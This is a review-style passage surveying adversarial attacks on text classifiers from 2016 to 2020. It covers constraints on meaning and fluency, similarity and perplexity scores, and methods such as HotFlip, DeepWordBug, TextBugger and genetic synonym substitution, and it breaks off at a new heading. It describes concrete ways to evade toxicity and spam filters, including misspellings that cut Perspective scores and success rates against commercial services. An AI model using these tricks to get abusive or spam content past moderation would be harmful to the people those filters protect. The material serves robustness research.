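# Fluency and meaning-preservation constraints in adversarial attacks on text classifiers

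## What an adversarial example in text is

An adversarial example in text is text that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using the one-line review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" made a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative reverse its prediction. A human reader takes both versions as advice to avoid the film.

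From about 2016, researchers wrote programs that find such changes automatically. They were interested partly in security, since spammers and abusive commenters want to get past filters, and partly in diagnosing models. If a plural "s" can flip the output, the model has probably not learned what makes a review negative. For both purposes, the altered text has to keep its meaning and read as if a person wrote it, which has proved hard to guarantee.

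### The tasks and the victim models

Most of the attacks target one of three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model classifies a text, usually a film or restaurant review, as positive or negative. In textual entailment, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes an example with the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The model predicted entailment with 86% confidence. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis, it predicted contradiction with 43% confidence. Hardly anyone would see a contradiction there, though it is debatable whether every such runner is a racer.

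Toxicity detection means classifying comments as abusive or not. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, among the deployed systems that text attacks could affect.

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked typical victim models, including a word-level convolutional network (CNN), a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and BERT. The CNN scans windows of three, four or five neighbouring words for phrases that help identify the class. The LSTM processes the text word by word, keeping a running summary. BERT is a larger network from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it on some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it, meaning they added one output layer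 and continued training on labelled examples of a particular task. Before any attack, the CNN, LSTM and BERT correctly classified about 80%, 82% and 86% of one-sentence film reviews.

### Why text needs rules that images do not

The idea of an adversarial example came to text from image recognition, where the rule was simple: nobody should be able to see the change. An image is a grid of numbers, and each number can move a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed for every pixel value the direction in which a small shift would raise the model's error, and then shifted all of them at once by the same tiny amount ε:

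x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ is the model's parameters and y is the correct label. An ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, changed the classifier's label for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the small shifts add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, they move the output by ε·m·n, so with enough pixels, an invisible change to each can change the output a lot.

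An attacker can change a pixel value by 0.007, but cannot do the same to "film", because words are discrete. Alzantot and colleagues draw this contrast between images and text, adding that a reader can see every word replacement and that a single one can overturn the meaning of a document. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still draws the same contrast. Changes below the level of words can be harder to see. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested spam filters against changes to a message's character encoding, such as look-alike letters, which a recipient would hardly notice on a screen. Swapping whole words is visible, so designers of those attacks need some other rule for what counts as a fair change.

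### The formal definition

Morris and colleagues put the problem in a form that covers most of the field. Let F be the victim model and x an input that F classifies correctly. The attack looks for an altered input x_adv such that

G(F, x_adv) is true, and C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

G is the goal function. In an untargeted attack it is true when F gives any wrong label, and in a targeted attack only when F gives one particular wrong label. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that the two goals are the same when there are only two classes. Each C_i is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that compares the altered text with the original. Jin and colleagues write the common special case, which uses a single similarity score, as F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x_adv) ≥ ε, where ε is now a minimum similarity.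 *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, defines them in much the same way.

The constraints C_i are the contentious part of the formula. The formula does not include a human reader's judgment, and having a person check every candidate is impractical when an attack tries hundreds of them, so attacks use automatic scores instead. But *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several studies in which word-level attacks changed the meaning despite such constraints.

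To search for an adversarial example, an attack also needs a transformation and a search method. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for building attacks, separates these from the goal and the constraints. The transformation generates possible changes, such as candidate replacements for each word. The search method determines which words to change, in what order, and which candidates to keep. In the library's example, a short review praises an actor's "perfect" performance. The transformation generates "spotless" as a replacement, the constraints allow it, and a BERT classifier now labels the review negative with 100% confidence.

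Two figures describe how well an attack does. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack finds an altered text that fools the model and passes the attack's own checks. After-attack accuracy is the victim model's accuracy when every successfully altered text replaces its original. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right and an attack succeeds on 72 of those 90, the attack success rate is 80% and the after-attack accuracy is 18%. Both figures depend on how strict the checks are. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a film review, and they remark that a higher cap would produce more successes but worse examples.

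### Four kinds of constraint

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, put no constraints on what counts as an adversarial example. Any input qualifies if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, even if it doesn't resemble an earlier input. They then classify attackers by what they are allowed to do. For example, one attacker might have to preserve the content of a given input, while another can submit anything that looks unsuspicious. Morris and colleagues adapted this scheme to language, with four kinds of constraint. They illustrate each constraint with a change to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

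| Constraint | Altered line | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning is different |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The line has a new grammatical error |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | A reader may suspect tampering |

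Overlap is the easiest to compute. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Edit distance has little to do with meaning. Four substitutions turn "summer" into "winter", while a good synonym may share no letters with the word it replaces.

Which constraints matter depends on the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing pirated PDFs doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the people who download them know that someone has handled the file and don't mind. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes in a small child's homework would stand out in an academic article.

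### Meaning, label and naturalness

Attack designers usually require the altered text to keep its meaning because they want the correct label to stay the same. Keeping the meaning keeps the label for most tasks, but not all. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label, and a model that changes its output in that case has made no mistake. It is easier to change the meaning without changing the correct label. If "film" becomes "play" in a scathing review, the text is about something else, but the correct label is still negative. That may be good enough for testing a sentiment classifier, but a spammer selling a particular product needs the message to stay the same.

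Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore have human readers judge altered texts on two criteria. An altered text has validity if readers still give it the original's correct label, and naturalness if they take it for ordinary human writing. A text can have one without the other. Changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "a winter's day" keeps the line natural but changes its meaning, while changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning but looks odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that attacks on systems that serve people need both, because hate speech fails at its purpose if nobody perceives it as hateful, and a phishing email in awkward English puts its reader on guard.

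Fluency is narrower than naturalness. A text is fluent if it is grammatical and easy to read, but a fluent sentence can still seem out of place to a reader.

### How programs score similarity and fluency

Automatic checks of meaning rely on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. These vectors are based on the idea that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a toy example. They take one snippet of text for each of three words and count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" appear within four words of that word. The vector for "cherry" is [1, 0, 1], for "strawberry" [0, 0, 2] and for "digital" [0, 1, 0].

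Cosine similarity compares two such lists by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For "cherry" and "strawberry" the top is 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×2 = 2. The lengths are √2 and 2, so the cosine is 2 / (2√2), or about 0.71. "Cherry" and "digital" share none of the counted neighbours, so their cosine is 0. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1. Practical word vectors work the same way, but they have a few hundred entries each and come from very large collections of text.

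Opposites are a problem for this method because they appear in nearly the same contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east" in one widely used set of vectors, and that both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". They adjusted trained vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Their method penalises antonym pairs whose cosine is above 0 and synonym pairs for any distance between them, while a third penalty keeps each word near its original neighbours. After the adjustment, the words nearest to "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", the last of which is not a synonym. These counter-fitted embeddings became a standard source of replacement words for attacks.

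A sentence encoder represents a whole sentence as a vector, just as word vectors represent single words. The usual one in this literature is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which turns any English sentence into 512 numbers. In *Universal Sentence Encoder*, Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared its similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.78 for the better of two versions. That is respectable on average, but the score for a single pair can still be far off.

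They also preferred to convert the cosine into an angle-based score, 1 − arccos(cos(u, v))/π. A pair with a cosine of 0.71 scores 0.75 on this scale, and a pair with a cosine of 0 scores 0.5. The same similarity threshold can therefore be strict under one measure and lax under the other, so readers need to know which one a paper used.

Neither score measures whether a replacement fits its sentence, so attackers turned to language models, which assign probabilities to words in context. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. To train BERT this way, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text at random, replaced most of those with a placeholder, and had the network predict the originals. BERT fine-tuned on labelled reviews serves as a victim model in this literature, but the original BERT can also suggest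 replacements for an attack on another classifier. The words it suggests fit the gap but may change the meaning, since both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "the acting was ___".

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for fluency. If the model gives the words of an n-word text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

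Perplexity can be thought of as the average number of equally likely words the model was choosing among at each step. Four words with a probability of 1/10 each give a perplexity of 10. If one of the four has a probability of 1/10,000 instead, the perplexity rises to 56. In a hundred-word text, the same unlikely word raises it only from 10 to 10.7. A low perplexity means that the wording is predictable, but it doesn't show whether the text still means what the original meant.

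### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for images. The attacker cannot get a new word directly from a gradient, but can use it to estimate which of many possible swaps would raise the model's error most. Roth and colleagues note that this takes a single backward pass through the network, though the estimate assumes the error changes almost linearly around the input, which it probably does not.

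With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's output. Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. both work in this setting and assume that the model returns a confidence score along with its label. The attacker can use the score to tell whether a change has moved the model closer to an error, even before the label flips. Gilmer et al. mention a stricter variant that also limits the number of queries.

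Real filters can give less information. Of the spam services that Salman and colleagues tested, two returned only whole-number scores, one from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 6. The phone apps in the same study showed only whether they had flagged the message.

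## Misspellings, added text and paraphrases, 2016–2018

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack with no constraint on meaning. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), counts it as the first attack on text. The target was an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model represented each word as 128 numbers, and Papernot and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a table of how strongly a small change in each number would affect the output.

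The attack took one word of the review at a time and chose a replacement from a dictionary D of 10,000 common words:

new word = the z in D that minimises ‖ sign(xᵢ − z) − sign(Jᵢ) ‖

Here xᵢ is the vector of the old word, z is the vector of a candidate, and Jᵢ is the part of the Jacobian for word i and the current label. The formula selects the candidate that lies most nearly in the direction that lowers the model's confidence. It compares only signs, so it can select a word with an unrelated meaning as easily as a synonym.

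Replacing an average of 9 words per 71-word review made the model misclassify all of the roughly 2,000 reviews it had trained on. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader can still guess that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work and did not test the altered reviews on readers.

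### Adding and removing words

Padding a message with innocent words is an old way to evade spam filters. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) trace the method to 2005, but point out that a message with enough innocent words added may no longer be spam.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, added text more carefully. One of their victim models sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film. They first collected the phrases that most influenced the model's decisions for each class. With white-box access they used gradients, and with black-box access they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how the confidence changed. "Historic" topped the list for Building. When they called the Uganda Securities Exchange a "historic"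 stock exchange, the model's prediction changed from Company (99.7% confidence) to Building (88.6%).

Where a single word would have looked odd, they inserted a whole sentence containing it, either found on the web or made up. To an entry on a French light aircraft, the Lionceau, they added that it "has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe", and the model labelled the entry Film. They called these additions forged facts and excluded only those that a web search could disprove. The entry is still about an aircraft, so its correct label hasn't changed, but the addition misleads readers. That might not matter to a spammer, but the attack falls far short of preserving the entry's meaning.

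Liang and colleagues also misspelled and removed words. Changing "film" to "flim" in one entry switched the classifier's prediction from Film, with 99.6% confidence, to Company, with 99.0% confidence. Removing "British" from "seven-part British television series" only lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%, so they usually combined removals with other changes.

They then gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students classified 94.8% of the altered texts correctly and 94.2% of the originals. They also marked 240 places where they suspected tampering, but only 12 of these matched any of the 594 real changes. This is a very good result for an attack, but people did part of the writing, spending about 15 minutes on each text. It shows what a careful person can do with a model's help, but is little evidence of how well a program would do alone.

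Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, used a program to edit film reviews so that a classifier would mislabel them. The program ranked the words of a review by how much each contributed to the predicted label, then worked down the list. If a word was an influential adverb, the program deleted it. Otherwise it chose a candidate from a pool of synonyms, typos and words typical of the film's genre. If the word was an adjective and the candidate an adverb, the program inserted the candidate before the word; if not, it replaced the word with the candidate. The pool included genre words because the same word can express different sentiments in different genres. For example, "hilarious" is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film.

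The attack with genre words reduced a CNN's accuracy on film reviews from 74.5% to 32.6%. Without them, accuracy fell only to 57.3%. The stronger version also changed the reviews more, with an average automatic similarity score of 0.92 against 0.97. Samanta and Mehta relied on that score and had no readers check the results. In one of their own examples, "real winner" became "real whiner", which is no longer praise. In another, "plotless comedy" became "plotless funny".

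### Changing single characters

Character-level attacks rely on readers being able to understand misspelled words. Gao and colleagues cite reading research in which people read words with swapped letters accurately and only about 11% more slowly. Many classifiers couldn't do this. A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed dictionary and treats any missing word as "unknown", so it can't connect "herat" to "heart".

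Models that read letter by letter have no dictionary to fall out of, but they turned out to be fragile too. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked one that sorted news items into four topics. Their method needs white-box access and depends on how such a model encodes text. Each position in a word has one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character that is there and 0 for all others. Replacing character a with character b at position j of word i therefore changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. To a first approximation, the model's loss J changes by

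∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾

where xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾ is the entry for b at that position and xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ the entry for a. If the two derivatives were 0.5 and −0.2, for example, the flip should raise the loss by about 0.7. HotFlip chooses the flip with the largest estimate. A single backward pass covers every possible flip, whereas trying them one by one would take about 14,000 forward passes for a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet.

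HotFlip uses a beam search to combine several changes. At each step, it keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts, recomputes the gradients for each and extends them by another change. It treats an inserted or deleted letter as a series of flips, because all the later letters in the word shift by one position.

By changing one character, turning "mood" into "mooP", HotFlip switched a classifier's label for a news item from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, the classifier mislabeled more than nine in ten texts with at least 90% confidence.

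To protect the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted a change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. Samanta and Mehta had earlier allowed only typos that were real words, such as "god" for "good", because a spell checker would catch the others. Both rules have a drawback, since a real word can mislead the reader and software can easily spot a non-word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label 600 news items, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered items. This is decent evidence of validity, though it doesn't show whether the texts looked natural.

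Gao and colleagues built DeepWordBug for attackers with black-box access. It first scores each word's importance. The simplest score is the drop in the model's confidence when the word is replaced with "unknown". Another compares the model's output on the text up to and including the word with its output on the text before it, and a third compares the output on the text from the word onward with the output on the text after it. DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-scoring words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. The choice of edit hardly matters against a word-level model, because the model treats nearly every misspelling as "unknown".

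DeepWordBug reduced an LSTM's accuracy on news topics from 90.5% to 24.8% with a limit of 30 character edits per text. That limit is generous for news items averaging 41 words, because at one edit per word the attack could misspell about three quarters of the words. A published example from a set of emails contains "yuo hvae" and "tp hte caethage". Gao and colleagues believed that most readers would understand such texts, but did not test this.

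They also found that about 70% of the "unknown" words in their email collection came from spam, so misspellings made legitimate mail look like spam more easily than they made spam look legitimate.

### Toxicity scores and other deployed services

In February 2017, shortly after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested misspellings on its public website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They took nine of the site's sample phrases, which had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and altered the abusive words by hand, putting a dot or spaces between letters, doubling a letter or swapping two. All nine scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Writing "idiiot" for "idiot" reduced one score from 84% to 20%, and writing "st.upid" for "stupid" reduced another from 86% to 2%.

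Perspective was fairly robust to random typos. But a misspelling that lowered the score of one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. Perspective also gave high scores to harmless phrases. Adding "not" to "you're an idiot" only lowered the score from 84% to 73%. The scores seem to have depended mainly on whether certain words were present.

Hosseini and colleagues assumed that a misspelled insult still reads as an insult, which is plausible for "idiiot". Samanta and Mehta objected that people easily notice such changes, so the altered texts may not be good adversarial examples. The two groups had different readers in mind, since a harasser may not care whether the victim notices a stray dot. Google has updated Perspective since then, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found troubling gaps when they tested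 it on a new set of comments.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, attacked deployed services on a larger scale. Under black-box access, TextBugger first finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then ranks the words in them by how much the confidence drops when it deletes each one. For each important word it tries five edits:

- inserting a space ("f oolish");
- deleting a letter ("folish");
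- swapping two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh");
- replacing a letter with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish");
- replacing the whole word with a neighbour in a space of word vectors ("silly").

For each word in turn, the attack keeps the edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence, stopping when the label flips. The USE vectors of the original and altered texts must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

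Li and colleagues tested toxicity services on Wikipedia comments and sentiment services on film reviews. They then ran a commercial spelling corrector over the altered texts and measured the attack success rate again.

| Service | Task | Attack success rate | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| ParallelDots | Toxicity | 82.1% | 40.3% |
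| Aylien | Toxicity | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| Google Cloud NLP | Sentiment | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | Sentiment | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | Sentiment | 100% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | Sentiment | 100% | 20.8% |

TextBugger changed 5.6% of the words when attacking Perspective. DeepWordBug changed 10% and succeeded only 33.5% of the time, partly because it picks its misspellings at random instead of comparing their effects.

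Li and colleagues ran the largest human study of this period. They showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 crowd workers, who assigned the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. The workers also marked anything suspicious, and found 30.1% of the attack's edits and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Online comments and amateur reviews contain many mistakes, so a few more don't stand out, but the same edits would probably be more noticeable in a newspaper.

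### Rewriting the whole sentence

Other researchers tried to avoid visible damage by having a program write a new sentence. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic examples while another learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator G turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence. They trained a second network, the inverter I, to go the other way. For an original sentence x and a victim model f, the adversarial example is

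x* = G(z*), where z* is the z closest to I(x) such that f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The program converts the original sentence into numbers that define a point, samples random points nearby and uses the generator to turn each into a sentence. If none of these sentences fools the classifier, the program widens the search. From those that do fool it, the program picks the one whose point is closest to the original. Neighbouring points are meant to represent sentences with similar meanings.

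The altered sentences often didn't keep the original meaning. One entailment example had the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog", which contradicts it. The weakest of three classifiers changed its answer when the hypothesis became "The man is walking by the dog". The most accurate one changed its answer only when the hypothesis became "A man is winning a race". That arguably still contradicts the premise, but it no longer mentions the dog and loses most of the original meaning.

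A pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question found the same pattern. Participants found 81% of the altered sentences similar to the original when the victim model was an LSTM with 70% accuracy, but only 58% when it was a model with 89% accuracy. The method returns the nearest sentence that causes an error, and that sentence tends to be farther from the original when the classifier is better. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants whether the correct label still held. They assumed that it would if the change was small enough, and acknowledged that it might not if the change was large.

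*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a network meant to change a sentence's grammar but keep its content. The network takes a sentence and a target structure, and writes a paraphrase with that structure. It might move a "because" clause from the end of a sentence to the beginning. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), such paraphrases significantly affected sentiment and entailment models. Iyyer and colleagues checked quality with automatic measures and human judges, and the judges found the paraphrases no worse than those of systems without control over structure. This result only compares systems, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular paraphrase kept its meaning.

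Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) combine automatic paraphrasing with human review. As *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes their method, a program generates paraphrases of a sentence until one changes the model's prediction or the similarity score drops below a threshold. From the successful paraphrases it extracts general rules, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun. It discards rules that do not preserve meaning and selects a small set that covers many inputs. A person then chooses the rules that expose real bugs. One human decision can therefore cover many texts, although a rule that preserves meaning in most sentences may still change it in some. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the program's rules fooled models more often than rules written by experts.

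### The turn to word substitution

Misspellings look wrong, and too many of them make a text hard to read. Vijayaraghavan et al. (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, warned that excessive misspelling could irreversibly change what a text means. Software can also correct misspellings. When Gao and colleagues put a simple autocorrector in front of an LSTM, its accuracy under DeepWordBug's one-letter insertions recovered from 12% to 82%, close to the 88% it had before the attack. But when the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy recovered only to 34%. Hosseini and colleagues also cautioned that spell checking might raise more false alarms.

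Paraphrases pass a spell checker, but attackers had little control over what the generator wrote. Zhao and colleagues described generative adversarial networks as brittle to train, and they had to balance three networks carefully to keep training from failing. Even when the generated text was grammatical, it could be about a different subject from the original.

Of TextBugger's five edits, whole-word replacement was the hardest for people to notice, and the spelling corrector undid fewer than 10% of these replacements. But TextBugger used it less than most of the others because few replacements were both close in meaning and damaging to the classifier. Some weren't English words, such as "helled", which replaced "hell" in one comment.

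Ebrahimi and colleagues faced the same shortage when they adapted HotFlip to whole words. They required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and their vectors to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace function words such as "the". Some replacements worked well. In a sarcastic review that called "Enigma" a "good" name for such an obtuse film, changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier and preserved the sarcasm. But with one or two replacements per sentence, they found only 41 such examples, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. A higher success rate would require better candidate words or looser constraints.

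## Synonym substitution with similarity limits, 2018–2020

A synonym substitution attack automatically replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier errs. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) write that researchers moved to word substitution after the partly handmade insertions of Liang and colleagues because it needs no human help.

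The attacks of 2018 to 2020 had more candidate substitutes to choose from than HotFlip's word-level version did. The candidates came mostly from word vectors and dictionaries, and most of the attacks used automatic similarity or fluency scores to filter out bad ones.

### The common procedure

Most of these attacks follow roughly the same steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by how much the victim model's prediction depends on them.
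2. List candidate replacements for a word.
3. Discard the candidates that fail the constraints, such as a minimum similarity score.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, query the victim model, and keep the candidate that does the most damage.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word.

The list of candidates is the transformation, the tests in step 3 are the constraints, and the remaining steps make up the search method. Some attacks skip the ranking and try every word, or pick words at random.

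The search method matters because an attack can't try every combination of substitutes. If ten words have eight candidates each, and each word can also stay unchanged, the text has 9¹⁰ possible versions, or about 3.5 billion. The attacks query the victim model only tens to thousands of times per text.

### Candidates from counter-fitted embeddings

Three of the attacks below take their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, so the quality of these vectors limits the quality of the attacks. Mrkšić and colleagues originally made the vectors to help dialogue systems tell requests for cheap restaurants from requests for expensive ones.

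The lists of synonyms and antonyms came from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and from a database of paraphrases. They contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Many words therefore appear in few pairs or none, and such a word moves only because its neighbours do.

The adjustment brought the vectors' similarity rankings of word pairs closer to human judgments. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a set already trained on paraphrases. The average human annotator reaches 0.78. Some bad pairs remained. The adjustment corrected "sunset" and "sunrise", which the paraphrase-trained set had rated as far too similar, but not "bride" and "groom" or "dinner" and "breakfast". An attack that swaps such words changes a fact in the text, even if their vectors are close.

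### Greedy search

Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, took the 15 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each word as candidates and set two limits on the altered text x′:

‖v − v′‖ < 0.2 and | log P(x′) − log P(x) | < 2

Here v and v′ are the averages of the word vectors in the original and altered texts. P is the probability of a text under a language model based on sequences of three words. Kuleshov and colleagues trained this model on the same texts as the classifier, so that it would learn what a typical restaurant review or news article looks like. A limit of 2 on the difference in natural logarithms means that the altered text can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times more or less probable than the original. They dropped this limit for spam, which was often too malformed for the language model to be useful.

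Averaging word vectors makes the similarity limit less strict for long texts. If each word vector has a length of 1, replacing one word in a 100-word review moves the average by at most 0.02, regardless of the new word's meaning.

At each step, the attack tries every allowed candidate for every word, without ranking the words first, and keeps the one change that most increases the score of the wrong label. It stops when that score reaches 0.7 or when it has replaced half of the words. The search is greedy and never goes back to an earlier step.

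On Yelp reviews, mostly of restaurants, the attack reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 95.3% to 24.0%. Random replacements from the same candidates reduced it only to 94.5%, so the damage depends on which synonyms are chosen. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest two reasons why some synonyms do damage. Words that people treat as equivalent, such as "definitely" and "certainly", can occur at different rates in positive and negative reviews, whether by chance or because of other uses of the word, and a classifier learns these differences. A replacement can also push the text's internal representation into a region that the network hasn't seen in training, as happens with images.

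In the human study, five crowd workers read each text, drawn from 100 originals per task and their altered versions. The workers correctly labelled 93% of the original Yelp reviews and 87% of the altered ones. Ratings of writing quality were almost identical, at 2.37 and 2.38 out of 5. On fake news, the workers correctly labelled only 64% of the originals and 58% of the altered articles, which is weak evidence about validity because they found the task hard even on the originals.

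Kuleshov and colleagues openly reported errors in their substitutions. The headline "isis claim responsibility for shooting" became "isis claim responsibility for filming", because a single vector represented both senses of "shooting". "Republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama". In one of the successful attacks they published, the "second worst" Thai food a customer had ever eaten became the "second largest", and a simple classifier's confidence that the review was negative fell from 99% to 0%. "Largest" is not a synonym for "worst", although a reader could still tell what the customer thought from the complaints in the rest of the review.

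### Genetic search

A greedy search can get stuck when no single change helps much but a combination would. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps many partly altered texts at once and combines them. It relies on a subroutine that makes one replacement:

- It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.
- It takes the eight nearest neighbours and drops any at a distance of more than 0.5.
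- A language model trained on a billion words ranks the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words, and only the best four remain.
- The subroutine inserts the one that most increases the victim model's score for the wrong label.

The attack starts by running this subroutine 60 times on the original, producing a population of 60 texts with one change each. If none of them fools the victim model, the attack creates a new generation. It keeps the best text unchanged. To make each of the others, it draws two parents at random, favoring texts closer to fooling the model, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. It then applies the subroutine once to the resulting text. The attack stops after 20 generations if no text has fooled the model.

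On film reviews, this attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that ran the subroutine without a population succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. On SNLI, a collection of short entailment pairs, the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words. The sentences in SNLI average nine words, so the attack has few words to replace.

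One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The LSTM's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. This is about as good as synonym substitution gets, because the new words are at least as negative as the old ones, though "the one part I regarded slightly funny" is ungrammatical.

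Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar each altered review was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues interpreted this as a small perceived difference, but the average is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so the volunteers seem to have noticed quite a lot of difference.

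Researchers still use evolutionary search to attack classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that lowered a CNN's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%. The attack has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint and changed about 21% of the words, nearly twice as many as the two attacks used for comparison.

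### Rewarding fluency

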